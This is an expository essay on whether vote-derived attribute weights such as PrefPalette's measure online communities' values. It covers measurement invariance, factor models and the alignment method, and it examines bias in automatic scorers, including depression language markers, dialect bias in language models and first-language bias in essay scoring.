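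The check's prediction also has a problem, because importance has no sign and should therefore rise with the size of a correlation, whether positive or negative. When sign is ignored, stimulation's lead over power shrinks to 0.10 against 0.06.

Li and colleagues explain the small correlations by saying that preferences have many causes, which is surely true. A vote depends on the topic, the hour, the joke in the comment above and much else, so one attribute could matter to a community and still have a correlation of only 0.10 with its votes, explaining 1 percent of their variation. But 100 pairs are too few to distinguish a small correlation from none, so if preferences have many causes, the study needs more pairs.

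A much larger sample still wouldn't settle whether the weights measure values, because the check compares one summary of the votes with another. It can show that members of r/AskHistorians upvote stimulating comments, but not that they value stimulation in Schwartz's sense of excitement and novelty in life. Li and colleagues acknowledge that human annotators have not directly validated the attribute dimensions, that the list of 19 is not exhaustive, and that upvotes may reflect local popularity more than what is desirable.

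### Tradition in a forum of bleak memes

*Face validity* means that a result looks right to people who know the subject. PrefPalette's profile of r/AskHistorians has face validity, but the high rank it gives tradition in r/2meirl4meirl does not. The same model produced both results, so face validity alone doesn't justify accepting the first and dismissing the second as noise.

The tradition result has several possible explanations. The forum may have its own customs, such as running jokes that members reward each other for repeating. The scorer may have learned to detect something that often accompanies talk of tradition, perhaps resignation or nostalgia. Members may upvote comments that mock family and religion. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (Borenstein, Arora and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern after scoring Reddit posts for how much they concern a value and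 for their attitude toward it. Tradition came up often in r/religion and r/atheism, and the attitude toward it was negative in both. A researcher could narrow down the explanations for r/2meirl4meirl by reading the comments where tradition got the most attention, and by retraining the model to see whether the result comes back.

Results that look right need the same treatment, because it is easy to find a plausible explanation afterward. Li and colleagues write that the model appropriately emphasizes empathy and supportiveness for r/confession, yet the most influential attributes they list for that forum are stimulation, directness and hedonism. It would be fairer to ask regular visitors to name a forum's top two attributes before they see the model's. Someone picking two of the 19 attributes at random would match at least one of the model's two about 20 percent of the time, so regulars would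 have to match clearly more often than that.

### What members and moderators say

Face validity relies on an outsider's impression of a community, but researchers can also ask its members. In *Making Online Communities 'Better'*, Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2021) asked 212 members of 627 Reddit communities to describe what they valued there, and sorted the answers into 29 values in nine categories. In *What Makes Online Communities 'Better'?*, Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2022) asked 2,769 people to rank nine values for communities they belonged to. On average, they ranked quality of content highest, and community size and democracy (members' input into moderators' decisions) lowest. Communities differed most on safety, which ranked first in 171 of them and last in 176.

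Respondents were describing what makes a forum good to be in, which votes could more plausibly reveal than the guiding principles in life that Schwartz calls values. A vote weight that matched such a survey would be good evidence of what members want from the forum, but only indirect evidence of what they value elsewhere.

In *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, Goyal and colleagues compared the values that GPT-4o had extracted from popular comments with two surveys. The extracted values included 11 of the 29 that members had reported. Another 11 of the 29, such as the size of the community, belong to categories that no comment could reveal, so the extraction matched 11 of the remaining 18. It also matched 14 of the 21 attributes that moderators had told Lambert, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2024) they wanted to encourage. The missing attributes included "supporting newcomers" and "asking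 questions."

This shows that the extracted list includes much of what is on the other list. Because both lists describe Reddit as a whole, the match doesn't show that the method measures any particular community's values correctly. A long enough extracted list would also match every item on the other list. Convergent evidence would require agreement at the level of communities, for example that the communities whose members talk most about inclusion are also the ones whose votes most reward it.

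*The Language of Approval* estimates how attributes of a post affect its odds of a high score, so its results can be compared with what people say they value. Half of what members said in the earlier survey concerned quality. Among the 115 moderators in Lambert's survey, 46 percent mentioned prosocial behavior, 36 percent quality and 23 percent participation. Goyal and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in readability, which is one aspect of quality, raised a post's odds of a high score by about 40 percent. Toxicity lowered the odds by about 5 percent, which fits the wish for prosocial behavior. The result for participation was mixed, because broad discussion prompts did well and posts full of questions did badly.

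The agreement on quality is loose because "quality" means whatever a community thinks is good, so almost any attribute that earns votes could count as a match. Prosocial behavior is more specific, and the evidence on it conflicts. Goyal and colleagues found a negative link between prosocial language and high scores in the 2016 comments, and the link was even more widespread in 2022, when it appeared in 82 percent of the communities with a significant result. At least by this measure, members' votes tend not to reward the prosocial behavior that moderators most often say they want.

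One reason may be that moderators and members want different things. Weld and colleagues found that moderators ranked safety, diversity and engagement higher, and democracy lower, than other members of the same community did. A weight fitted to members' votes could therefore be right even if it doesn't match the moderators' views. Li and colleagues prefer votes to surveys partly because people asked about their tastes may give the respectable answer, claiming to like a nature documentary when they would rather watch *Love Island*. Because votes and surveys have different faults, agreement between them is persuasive, but a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong.

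Noise in either measure also makes agreement look worse than it is. If two measures have reliabilities $R_1$ and $R_2$ (the share of the variation in each that is not random error), the correlation between them is about

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}.$$

If the true correlation is 0.7 and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, a researcher would observe a correlation of only 0.44. The same effect matters for interpreting a study by Weld and colleagues, who tried to predict survey answers from 14 public features of a community and its members, such as age and size. Their model had an AUROC of 0.667 at distinguishing communities in the top quarter for a value from those in the bottom quarter, and using 74 features did not help much. But the test included communities with as few as three survey responses, and their own analysis suggested that averages become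 stable only at about 15, so error in the survey probably lowered the AUROC.

A different kind of trace can serve as another method. In 2020, Reddit users could pay to give a post an award or "gold", and Goyal and colleagues fitted the same model to these as to upvotes. Broad discussion prompts raised the odds of an award too, but only by 15 percent, and posts full of questions again did worse. Adverbs raised a post's score but slightly lowered its chance of an award. Talk of money was associated with awards and gold but had no clear effect on scores. Goyal and colleagues conclude that free and paid approval express different forms of community value. Campbell and Fiske would first have suspected that the differences came from the method. People who pay to reward a post are probably a small and unusual group, and some attributes may matter only to them.

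Borenstein and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison with Schwartz's questionnaires, but they used what people write instead of how they vote. They ran their classifiers on posts and comments with at least ten upvotes. Across the forums of the 50 US states, the amount of talk about tradition correlated at 0.55 with a survey of conservative ideology and at 0.63 with a survey of religiosity. These correlations are respectable, but the amount of talk doesn't show whether people were speaking for tradition or against it, and residents of religious states may simply discuss religion more.

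The agreement disappeared when Borenstein and colleagues compared countries. They compared all ten values in the forums of 32 countries with questionnaire results for the same countries, and the correlations averaged −0.03. They suggest that Reddit's users differ from the people who answer questionnaires, or that people react differently online. The classifiers may also have misread the posts, many of which had been machine-translated. Giving the questionnaire to the people who wrote the posts would remove the difference between the two groups as an explanation.

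## How can one test that a measure works the same way in every group?

When Borenstein and colleagues compared Reddit with questionnaires across 32 countries, they had to assume that a questionnaire score means the same thing in every country. That assumption would fail if people in one country chose the top of a rating scale more readily than people elsewhere, because their average score for tradition would be higher even if tradition mattered no more to them. Attribute weights have the same weakness, since a weight of 1.0 may represent different levels of a value in different communities.

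A measure has *measurement invariance* if people with the same level of the construct have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group. Pokropek and Pokropek (2021), in *Deep Neural Networks for Detecting Statistical Model Misspecifications*, write this as a statement of conditional independence, following the psychologist Mellenbergh:

$$P(x \mid \eta, g) = P(x \mid \eta).$$

Here $x$ is a person's score, $\eta$ is their level of the construct, and $g$ is their group. When a measure is invariant, learning someone's group would not help us predict their score if we already knew their level. The groups can still differ in their average levels. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) warns against confusing invariance with equal scores, because comparable scores may be very different.

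### Loadings and intercepts

Nobody can observe $\eta$, so researchers ask several questions about the same construct and fit a *factor model*. For person $i$'s answer to question $p$ in group $g$, the model is

$$x_{ip} = \nu_{pg} + \lambda_{pg}\,\eta_i + \varepsilon_{ip}.$$

The *intercept* $\nu_{pg}$ is the expected answer from someone whose level of the construct is zero. The *loading* $\lambda_{pg}$ is how much the answer rises with each extra unit of the construct, and $\varepsilon_{ip}$ is random error.

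Suppose two groups have the same average level of the construct, 2, and a question has the same loading in both, 0.5. Its intercept is 1.0 in one group and 1.6 in the other, perhaps because a translator chose a milder word. The average answers are

$$1.0 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2.0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.6 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2.6.$$

The gap of 0.6 comes entirely from the intercepts. An analyst who assumed an intercept of 1.0 in both groups would estimate the second group's level as $(2.6 - 1.0)/0.5 = 3.2$ when it is really 2.

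Unequal loadings distort comparisons of how strongly the construct is related to other variables in each group. As long as age is unrelated to the error, the covariance between age and an answer is the loading $\lambda$ times the covariance between age and the construct. The intercept doesn't affect this covariance because it is a constant. But if the loading is 0.5 in one group and 0.25 in the other, age will seem to matter twice as much in the first group even when it matters equally in both.

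Leitgöb and colleagues set out four levels of invariance, each of which includes the ones above it:

| Level | What is the same in every group | What researchers may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure which construct | Nothing yet |
| Metric | Loadings | Relationships with other variables |
| Scalar | Intercepts | Group averages as well |
| Strict | Error variances | The same as for scalar |

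Most applied studies stop at the scalar level, because strict invariance permits no further comparisons in this model.

### Fitting the models in turn

The usual procedure is *multigroup confirmatory factor analysis*. A researcher fits the factor model to all the groups, first letting each group have its own loadings and intercepts. If the model fits acceptably and every question has a reasonably strong loading, she accepts configural invariance. She then forces the loadings to be equal across groups, and then the intercepts as well. Each model is a restricted version of the one before, so it cannot fit better, and she has to decide how much loss of fit to tolerate.

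A chi-square test of the change in fit is too strict in large samples, where even trivial differences are statistically significant, so researchers use fit indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with one in which the questions are unrelated (best value 1). The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's complexity (best value 0). *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) traces a common rule to Chen, who recommended in 2007 that a restriction should change the CFI by no more than 0.01 and the RMSEA by no more than 0.015. For example, if the CFI falls from 0.970 to 0.964 when the loadings are made equal, and then to 0.930 when the intercepts are too, the measure has metric but not scalar invariance by this rule. The rule does not measure how large the error in a comparison of averages would be.

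When only a few questions cause the failure, the researcher can estimate their loadings or intercepts separately in each group and rely on the rest. This is called *partial invariance*, and by convention it requires at least two questions that work the same way in every group. Simulations have produced conflicting results on whether two are enough, though Leitgöb and colleagues cite a detailed one from 2019 that found partial invariance sufficient under various conditions. The researcher also has to identify correctly which questions work the same way in every group. If three out of five questions have shifted in the same direction, the model may fit best when she treats the other two as the ones that shifted.

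This search becomes unwieldy with many groups. The 45 communities in Li and colleagues' study of Reddit make 990 pairs. The *alignment method*, which Asparouhov and Muthén introduced in 2014, automates the work. A construct has no natural unit, so the method first sets its mean to 0 and its standard deviation to 1 in every group, which gives each group provisional loadings $\lambda^0_{pg}$ and intercepts $\nu^0_{pg}$. It then tries other means $\alpha_g$ and standard deviations $\psi_g$, which change the loadings and intercepts to

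$$\lambda_{pg} = \frac{\lambda^0_{pg}}{\psi_g}, \qquad \nu_{pg} = \nu^0_{pg} - \frac{\lambda^0_{pg}}{\psi_g}\,\alpha_g.$$

Every choice of means and standard deviations fits the data equally well, so the method picks the one that makes the loadings and intercepts most alike across groups. It does this by minimizing a total penalty, to which a difference of size $\delta$ adds $\sqrt[4]{\delta^2 + 0.0001}$. A difference of 0.16 adds 0.40 and a difference of 0.64 adds 0.80, so the penalty is lower for one large difference than for four small ones with the same total. This is sensible if most questions work alike across groups and a few work very differently.

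Asparouhov and Muthén first suggested that group comparisons are usually safe if no more than 20 percent of the loadings and intercepts differ, and later allowed a larger share. But Pokropek and Pokropek cite a simulation by Lin in which the method flagged the wrong parameters when the groups had different averages, and researchers mostly compare groups because they expect such differences.

If many loadings and intercepts differ slightly between groups, a Bayesian version of the model may be more suitable. The researcher assumes in advance that these differences are close to zero, for example with a variance of 0.01, which puts 95 percent of them between −0.2 and 0.2. Leitgöb and colleagues caution that the choice of variance can affect the ranking of countries even when the model seems to fit well.

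### How Schwartz's questionnaires have fared

Full invariance is rare in survey data, including data from Schwartz's value questionnaires. In *Bringing Values Back In* (2008), Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz tested the 21-question version from the European Social Survey on samples from 20 countries. They could distinguish only seven values, because they had to merge tradition with conformity, power with achievement, and universalism with benevolence. The seven had metric invariance across all 20 countries, but scalar invariance across only a subset. With these data, researchers could compare how strongly values are associated with attitudes to immigration in all 20 countries, but could compare average levels of the values only within the subset.

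The questionnaire had two or three questions for each value, and a longer one might separate more of them. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about attribute weights. PrefPalette gives each community separate importance scores for tradition and conformity, even though a survey that asked people directly could not tell the two apart. Part of the mismatch that Borenstein and colleagues found between Reddit and national questionnaires could also come from the questionnaires, if differences in intercepts shifted the national averages.

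### Testing votes, replies and shares

An analyst who has only one attribute weight per community cannot test whether the measure works the same way in each. A group's average on one indicator is $\nu + \lambda\alpha$, where $\nu$ is the intercept, $\lambda$ is the loading and $\alpha$ is the group's average level of the construct. All three are unknown, so a difference between two communities' averages could come from any of them. Several indicators make a test possible. If the loadings and intercepts are the same in every community, differences in $\alpha$ alone must account for the differences on all the indicators, and they may not.

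In each group, $k$ indicators supply $k$ averages, $k$ variances and $k(k-1)/2$ covariances. The configural model has $3k$ unknowns, because each indicator has an intercept, a loading and an error variance. Two indicators supply 5 numbers for 6 unknowns, which is too few to estimate the model. Three indicators supply 9 numbers for 9 unknowns, so the model fits almost any data perfectly. The configural level then can't be tested, but one can still test whether loadings and intercepts are equal across groups. Four indicators supply 14 numbers for 12 unknowns, which is enough to test every level.

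To compare the comedy and advice communities from the earlier example, the analyst could use different actions as indicators: how much more often each member upvotes, replies to and shares funny comments than other comments. Or she could use only upvotes and fit each member's humor weight separately in threads about work, family, money and health. In both cases she needs records of individual members, because she estimates the loadings from differences between members of the same community. Platforms have such records, but public Reddit data include only the total votes for each comment. With totals, she could treat comments as the units and test whether votes, replies and shares reflect a comment's reception in the same way in both communities. She would still have to infer members' values from the reception of comments.

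Suppose she has the individual records, and the construct is how much a member cares about humor. Configural invariance would mean that in both communities, members who upvote more jokes also reply to and share more of them. This could easily fail, because members of the advice community may reply to a joke to object to it, and then replies would not rise with upvotes there.

Metric invariance would mean that the same increase in caring about humor produces the same increase in upvotes in both communities, and likewise for replies and shares. If advice members upvote nearly everything out of courtesy, their upvotes depend less on what they care about, so the loading is lower in their community. Comparing how caring about humor varies with age between the two communities would then be misleading.

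Scalar invariance would mean that members who care equally about humor treat jokes the same way in every community. Shares are a likely exception, since people may not want to pass on a thread about a stranger's divorce, however funny the replies. If the intercept for shares is 1.0 in the advice community and 1.6 in the comedy community, an analyst who looks only at shares will find a false gap of 0.6. If upvotes and replies show no such gap, she can tell from the test that shares are the exception and give them a separate intercept in each community.

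Education researchers have already fitted factor models to clicks. In *Counting clicks is not enough*, Fincham, Joksimovic and colleagues (2019) studied student engagement (a student's involvement in a course) because researchers were measuring it in so many ways that it was unclear whether they were measuring the same thing. They used exploratory factor analysis to find which activity metrics went together, then confirmed the resulting model on a separate part of the data. They also related the factors to student outcomes and checked the model across course settings, finding it broadly consistent with educational theory across domains.

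For the last check, Fincham and colleagues used a *multiple indicators, multiple causes* (MIMIC) model, which lets the setting affect both the construct and the individual indicators. If students in one course post more than their level of engagement predicts, the setting has a direct effect on posting, which is equivalent to a different intercept for that course. But the standard MIMIC model has one set of loadings for all groups, so, as Leitgöb and colleagues note, a good fit is not evidence that the loadings are equal. If a course requires weekly posts, for example, posting reveals little about how engaged a student is. Its loading is then low, and the standard check could miss this. Multigroup factor analysis would test directly whether the loadings differ.

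A factor model can show that some clicks correlate with each other, but not that they correlate with engagement as students experience it. *Behavioral trace data in an online learning environment* (2024) compared traces with reports of effort, attention and interest from 764 university students. Several trace indicators together accounted for some of the variation in the reports. Studies of community values could use the same design, with a values questionnaire in place of the engagement reports.

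### What a passed test can miss

Some biases leave no mark on an invariance test. Suppose every intercept in the comedy community is higher by the loading times some constant $c$. The average on each indicator is then

$$\nu_p + c\lambda_p + \lambda_p\alpha = \nu_p + \lambda_p(\alpha + c),$$

which is exactly what the analyst would see if the members really cared more about humor by $c$. This could happen if the comedy forum's layout puts jokes where members are most likely to see them, so that upvotes, replies and shares of jokes all rise together. Adding more indicators from the same page wouldn't help. She would need one that the layout does not affect, such as a survey answer.

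Indicators can also pass the test when they measure the wrong construct. If members of both communities upvote, answer and share jokes because jokes are short, all three indicators may have equal loadings and intercepts in both places, which would make them an invariant measure of a preference for brevity. Bratt argues more generally that measurement invariance does not guarantee equivalent measurement, and criticizes researchers who treat a passed test as a guarantee.

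Votes and clicks raise a further difficulty because they are yes-or-no actions. Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023), in *Does strict invariance matter?*, show that scalar invariance is not enough to compare the average level of a construct between groups when the indicators have only two possible values. To see why, write the probability that a member upvotes a joke as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(\tau - \lambda\eta)/s}},$$

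where $\tau$ is a threshold, the counterpart of an intercept, and $s$ is the amount of noise. Let $\lambda$ and $\tau$ both be 1 and consider a member with $\eta = 0$. If $s$ is 1, she upvotes the joke with probability 0.27. If $s$ is 2, the probability is 0.38, and an analyst who assumes equal noise would conclude that $\eta$ is 0.5. Haphazard voting pushes rare actions toward even odds, so it can look like enthusiasm.

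### Does a failed test rule out comparison?

The standard view is that comparing group averages requires scalar invariance. Without it, Leitgöb and colleagues write, a difference between the averages may be an artifact of the method. In *Position*, a paper on giving human personality tests to language models, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) also treat invariance as necessary for valid comparisons. If it fails, they say, either the test is flawed or the construct differs between the groups.

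The political scientist Christian Welzel, who studies values across countries, has disputed this for a decade. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), a reply on a critic's blog, he complained that scholars reject measures for lacking "internal coherence" even when the measures have strong "external linkages" to the things they ought to predict. His position has a respected precedent in Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network.

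Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance?*, traced much of the non-invariance between countries to the arithmetic of answer scales with fixed ends. If answers lie between 0 and 1 and their average is $m$, their variance can be at most $m(1-m)$. This maximum is 0.25 when the average is 0.5, but less than 0.05 when it is 0.95. In a country where nearly everyone gives the top answer, there is little variation for the questions to share, so the loadings can differ from those elsewhere even if everyone understands the questions the same way. Welzel and colleagues concluded that non-invariance is poor evidence of different understanding, and that it does not harm a measure's links with other variables.

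The arithmetic is correct, and it applies to traces. If comedy members upvote almost every joke, the upvotes can reveal little about which members care most about humor. However, a logistic model, which is designed for yes-or-no data, allows for this ceiling, so analysts of votes can avoid much of the problem by using one. Not all failures come from the ends of the scale. Pokropek and Pokropek trained a neural network to find questions that work differently in different countries, and it correctly identified items in the European Social Survey that were known to be mistranslated. *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* (2024) points out that the standard tests don't show why invariance fails, so analysts have to investigate the cause separately.

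The two sides also disagree about how the construct relates to its indicators. The factor model is *reflective*, meaning that the construct causes the answers, so the answers should correlate. In a *formative* model, the indicators make up the construct. Bratt's example is alcohol consumption, which a survey can measure by adding up several kinds of drink, whether or not people who drink more of one also drink more of another. Welzel and colleagues argue that composite measures of values are formative, in which case the factor model is the wrong test. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that Welzel and colleagues gave too little theoretical support for this view and ignored its disadvantages for validation.

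Whether behavioral traces need invariance tests depends on what the analyst claims. A platform can define engagement as the total of clicks, replies and shares, and compare the totals of two communities without a factor model. But if the analyst says that members upvote jokes because they value humor, she needs a reflective model, in which the value causes the votes. An analyst who avoids invariance tests by treating the score as a total cannot consistently interpret that total as a measure of motive.

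According to Bratt, Welzel and colleagues also argue that country averages avoid the problem because errors cancel out over thousands of respondents. This is true of random errors, but not of a difference in intercepts. With a million people in each group, the averages in the worked example would still be 2.0 and 2.6. Such differences shrink only when they run in opposite directions for different questions and so cancel out in the average over questions.

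The argument from external linkages is harder to answer. If a country's score on a values questionnaire predicts its laws and institutions as theory says it should, it seems unreasonable to discard the score because of a fit index. But Meuleman and colleagues object that checking a score against outside variables already assumes that the scores are comparable. Fischer, Poortinga and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, agree with Welzel that narrow use of factor analysis can mislead. Yet their simulations and World Values Survey data suggest that results can match theoretical expectations and still be biased. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, replied to both papers by restating the arithmetic argument with a mathematical proof and an empirical example.

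A small calculation shows how bias can affect an external check. Suppose a community's score is the sum of its true level and a bias, which vary equally across communities and are unrelated to each other. If the true level correlates with an outside measure at $r_t$ and the bias correlates with it at $r_b$, then the score correlates with it at

$$r = \frac{r_t + r_b}{\sqrt 2}.$$

If $r_t$ is 0.30 and the bias is unrelated to the outside measure, the score's correlation with that measure is only 0.21. If $r_b$ is 0.50, the correlation rises to 0.57, which makes the score look much better than it is. If $r_b$ is −0.30, the correlation is zero. An analyst could get an inflated correlation like the 0.57 if her attribute scorer counted any mention of church as traditional and she validated her tradition weights against church attendance.

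Kusano and colleagues (2025) argue in *The mismeasure of culture* that invariance testing grew out of concern for fairness in high-stakes decisions about individuals. They think it rarely suits comparisons between societies, where it can obscure the differences researchers want to study, and propose checking whether a measure relates to other variables as expected. A commentary, *The mismeasure of comparability*, agrees that invariance should not be a gatekeeper. But in simulations matched to their data, differences in thresholds or intercepts weakened the correlations between countries' scores and outside indices, inflated them when the bias ran in the same direction as the construct, and suppressed them when it ran in the opposite direction.

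Other critics object to making invariance a precondition for research. Bratt reports that Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023) find the tests useful for understanding data but deny that the tests can replace the harder, non-statistical work of showing that a measure is equivalent across groups. Funder and Gardiner (2024) call the "prohibitionist tone" of the discussion unscientific and fear that it will favor researchers who collect data only on their own campus over those who make the effort to work in several countries.

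Bratt compared levels of social and political trust using 546,954 responses to the European Social Survey, from 39 countries over 11 rounds. Simple averages of the answers gave countries practically the same positions as factor scores that allowed for some non-invariance. He concludes that simple averages can be good enough for describing group differences, though they tend to understate the uncertainty and their suitability depends on the data. The agreement between the two methods is reassuring about comparisons of trust in Europe, but it doesn't show that either set of scores is free of bias, because a bias that affected all the questions in proportion to their loadings would remain in both.

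Another option is to compare response patterns instead of averages. In *An Unsupervised Learning Approach to Evaluate Questionnaire Data*, Hahn-Klimroth, Dierkes and Kleespies (2023) sort completed questionnaires into typical patterns and compare how common each one is in each group. This would suit a forum divided over jokes, because the two camps would show up as separate patterns. Hahn-Klimroth and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data, however, and the same pattern could still mean different things in different groups.

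The critics seem right that a failed test shouldn't automatically end a comparison. An analyst can ask how much the intercepts would have to differ to overturn her conclusion. In the worked example, a difference of 0.6 accounts for the whole gap between the groups. If the gap were 3.0, the intercepts would have to differ five times as much, and she might reasonably doubt that they do. To judge this, she needs an estimate of how much intercepts vary, which she can get only by measuring several indicators.

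Attribute weights have not yet been shown to meet the critics' more permissive standard. Welzel's defense of values questionnaires depends on their strong links with outside variables. PrefPalette's community profiles have not been tested for invariance or compared with a values survey of the same communities.

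## Do automatic attribute scores mean the same thing in every group?

The logit model treats each comment's humor score as correct, so scoring errors carry over into the humor weight it estimates. If the scorer misses half the jokes in the advice community, the model counts votes for those jokes as votes for unfunny comments, and the members seem to care less about humor than they do.

Test designers look for a similar fault in single questions. A question that fails measurement invariance has *differential item functioning*, meaning that people in one group are more likely to give a certain answer than people in another group with the same level of the trait being measured. For example, a vocabulary question about yachts may be harder for poor children than for rich children who know just as many words.

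Tay, Woo and colleagues (2022), in *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine Learning Measurement Bias*, extend the idea to trained models. A model has *machine-learning measurement bias* if it gives people with the same true level different predicted scores depending on their group, or if its predictions are more accurate for one group than for another. In practice, the "true level" is whatever score the model was trained to predict, such as a questionnaire result, and it may contain errors.

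Suppose members of a comedy forum and an advice forum rate their own forum's comments for humor, and we take the comments they rate 3. If the scorer gives these comments an average of 3.0 in the comedy forum and 2.2 in the advice forum, its predicted levels differ between the forums. If the average is 3.0 in both but the scores are much more scattered in the advice forum, the scorer's accuracy differs.

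A higher average score for all the comedy community's comments would not be evidence of bias, since those comments probably are funnier. Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing*, point out that a measure of height isn't biased because it finds men taller than women. By their definition, a scorer that overrates every comment in both forums by one point is inaccurate but unbiased. Equal averages don't rule out bias either, because a scorer might rate one forum's best jokes too high and its worst too low, so that the errors cancel. Tay and colleagues therefore recommend comparing groups at several levels of the construct.

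### Where the bias comes from

Tay and colleagues list four sources of bias in the data and two in the training of the model. Their own examples mostly concern personality, but each source has a counterpart in scoring comments:

| Source | What differs between groups | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Data: labels | How well the training labels reflect the construct | Raters who never visit the advice community label its dry jokes as serious |
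| Data: platform | How people's general traits relate to those they show on the platform | Polite people insult each other in the comedy community as a game |
| Data: expression | Which behavior expresses the same level | One forum shows politeness with thanks, another with brevity |
| Data: features | How well software turns behavior into numbers | A word list lacks one forum's slang |
| Training: choice of features | Which features the model uses | The model uses emoji in one forum and wording in the other |
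| Training: weighting | How much each feature counts | An exclamation mark counts double in one forum |

Errors can accumulate across the steps of automatic scoring. Tay and colleagues describe a system that transcribes speech, scores the transcript for positive tone, and uses that score to predict personality. Speech recognition is less accurate for dialects, so the tone scores and personality predictions for dialect speakers are based on worse transcripts.

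The two training sources are open to dispute. Using different features for different groups is like giving them different tests, which psychometricians regard as bias in itself. But if two groups express politeness differently, a separate model for each may give more accurate scores. Tay and colleagues acknowledge this tension without resolving it. PrefPalette uses one scorer per attribute for all 680 communities, so it avoids bias from separate models but is still exposed to all four data problems.

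### Depression and the word "I"

Depression research has a well-documented case of language that signals a construct in one group but not in another. Earlier studies had found that people with depression use "I," "me" and "my" more often. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) tested whether this holds for both Black and White Americans. They recruited 868 Facebook users, half Black and half White, with the two groups similar in age and gender balance. Participants filled in the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, and shared their status updates.

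Rai and colleagues found that White participants with more severe depression used "I" more. Black participants used "I" more overall, but their use did not vary with depression. A scorer that counted the word would therefore tend to rate Black users as more depressed, without identifying which of them were. Of the 23 negative-emotion topics related to depression in the whole sample, five, including self-criticism and worthlessness, were related to it only among White participants.

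They then trained one model on each group's posts, using similar amounts of text, and tested both models on both groups. These are the correlations between predicted and reported depression:

| | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on White participants | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Trained on Black participants | 0.204 | 0.126 |

The model trained on White participants accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in depression among White participants and less than 2 percent among Black participants (the squares of the correlations in the top row). Training on Black participants' posts did not help, so a lack of Black users in the training data can't be the whole explanation.

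Two letters to the journal criticized the study. Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, found it odd that the model trained on Black participants did better on White ones, since models usually do best on data like their training data. Wang also wrote that the study left out experimental details and made weak use of BERT, a language model it had tried as an alternative. The odd result may be due to chance. With 434 people in each group, the gap between 0.204 and 0.126 is about 1.2 standard errors, while the gap between 0.392 and 0.132 is about 4.

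De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, argued that people may keep feelings of depression out of public posts, and that newer models might understand Black users' writing better. Both critics objected to Rai and colleagues' suggestion that depression may not show in Black people's language at all. The data don't establish that explanation, and the questionnaire might also work differently in the two groups. Whatever the reason, the same method gave useful scores for one group and nearly useless ones for the other, which remains a practical problem.

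The marker may also fail in other languages. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no significant link between first-person singular pronouns and the severity of depression in Korean patients. This may be because all the patients had bipolar disorder, or because Korean speakers often leave out "I" when the subject is clear.

### Dialects and languages

Language models can also treat the same content differently depending on its dialect. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested which adjectives ten models associate with speakers of different varieties of English. Nine of the ten attached more negative adjectives to speakers of African American English in a scenario about a neighbor, and all ten did so in one about a roommate. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports a bias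 in the same direction across the dialects it covers. To check whether the models were reacting to dialect as if it were garbled text, the researchers compared it with standard German containing random errors. The models predicted the dialect text more easily, which suggests that they were familiar with it.

Automatic scores aren't always biased against dialect. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) tested reward models, which score text for quality, on words and word fragments found only in a dialect or only in standard American English. The models mostly scored the dialect ones higher. These studies did not test humor or politeness scores, but they show that an analyst can't correct for dialect by assuming its speakers always score too low.

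A scorer can also rank texts correctly in every language and still use a different scale in each. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave eight models the same questions and answers in 23 languages, with professional translations. Average ratings differed by up to half a point on a five-point scale between languages, and languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores. The models' accuracy at picking the better of two answers was often above 90 percent. But with one cutoff for all languages, the share of answers that passed differed by as much as 43 percentage points.

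A constant shift of this kind does little harm to attribute weights if it affects a whole community equally. The logit model uses only the difference between two comments under the same post, so the shift cancels. In a bilingual forum, though, it may not cancel, because a Hindi comment might score half a point higher than an equally supportive English one. A stretched scale distorts the weights even in a forum with one language. If the scorer spreads the same range of humor over twice as many points in one forum as in another, it still orders every pair correctly, but the fitted weight is half as large.

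Similar overall accuracy can also hide a bias. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, used a language model to score 12,100 English essays by speakers of 11 other languages. Human raters had already sorted the essays into low, medium and high bands. The model agreed with the raters on 76.5 percent of the German speakers' essays and 79.1 percent of the Japanese speakers' essays. Among essays the raters had placed in the high band, however, it agreed on 85.6 percent of the German speakers' essays and only 51.6 percent of the Japanese speakers'. In the medium band, agreement was higher for the Japanese speakers, at 91.9 percent compared with 63.6 percent for the German speakers.

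Within the same band, speakers of European languages scored 0.21 to 0.33 points higher than speakers of East Asian languages. Gayed found no sign that the gap came from how often each group appeared in the training data. He acknowledges that the speakers of European languages may have written better essays within each band, which seems likely to explain at least part of the gap. 61 percent of the German speakers' essays were in the high band, compared with 17 percent of the Japanese speakers', and a stronger group will usually have more essays near the top of any band.

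### What PrefPalette's scorers agree with

PrefPalette's scorers order held-out rewrites almost perfectly, with the lowest accuracy (98.4 percent) for sarcasm in comments. But that order is the one Li and colleagues requested from Llama 3 405B, and members of r/MaliciousCompliance might order the same comments differently.

The average could also hide complete failure in one community. If each of the 680 communities supplied the same number of test pairs, a scorer could get every pair from one community wrong and its average accuracy would fall by only 0.15 percentage points. As in the translation study, even perfect ordering within each community would not show that scores are on the same scale across communities.

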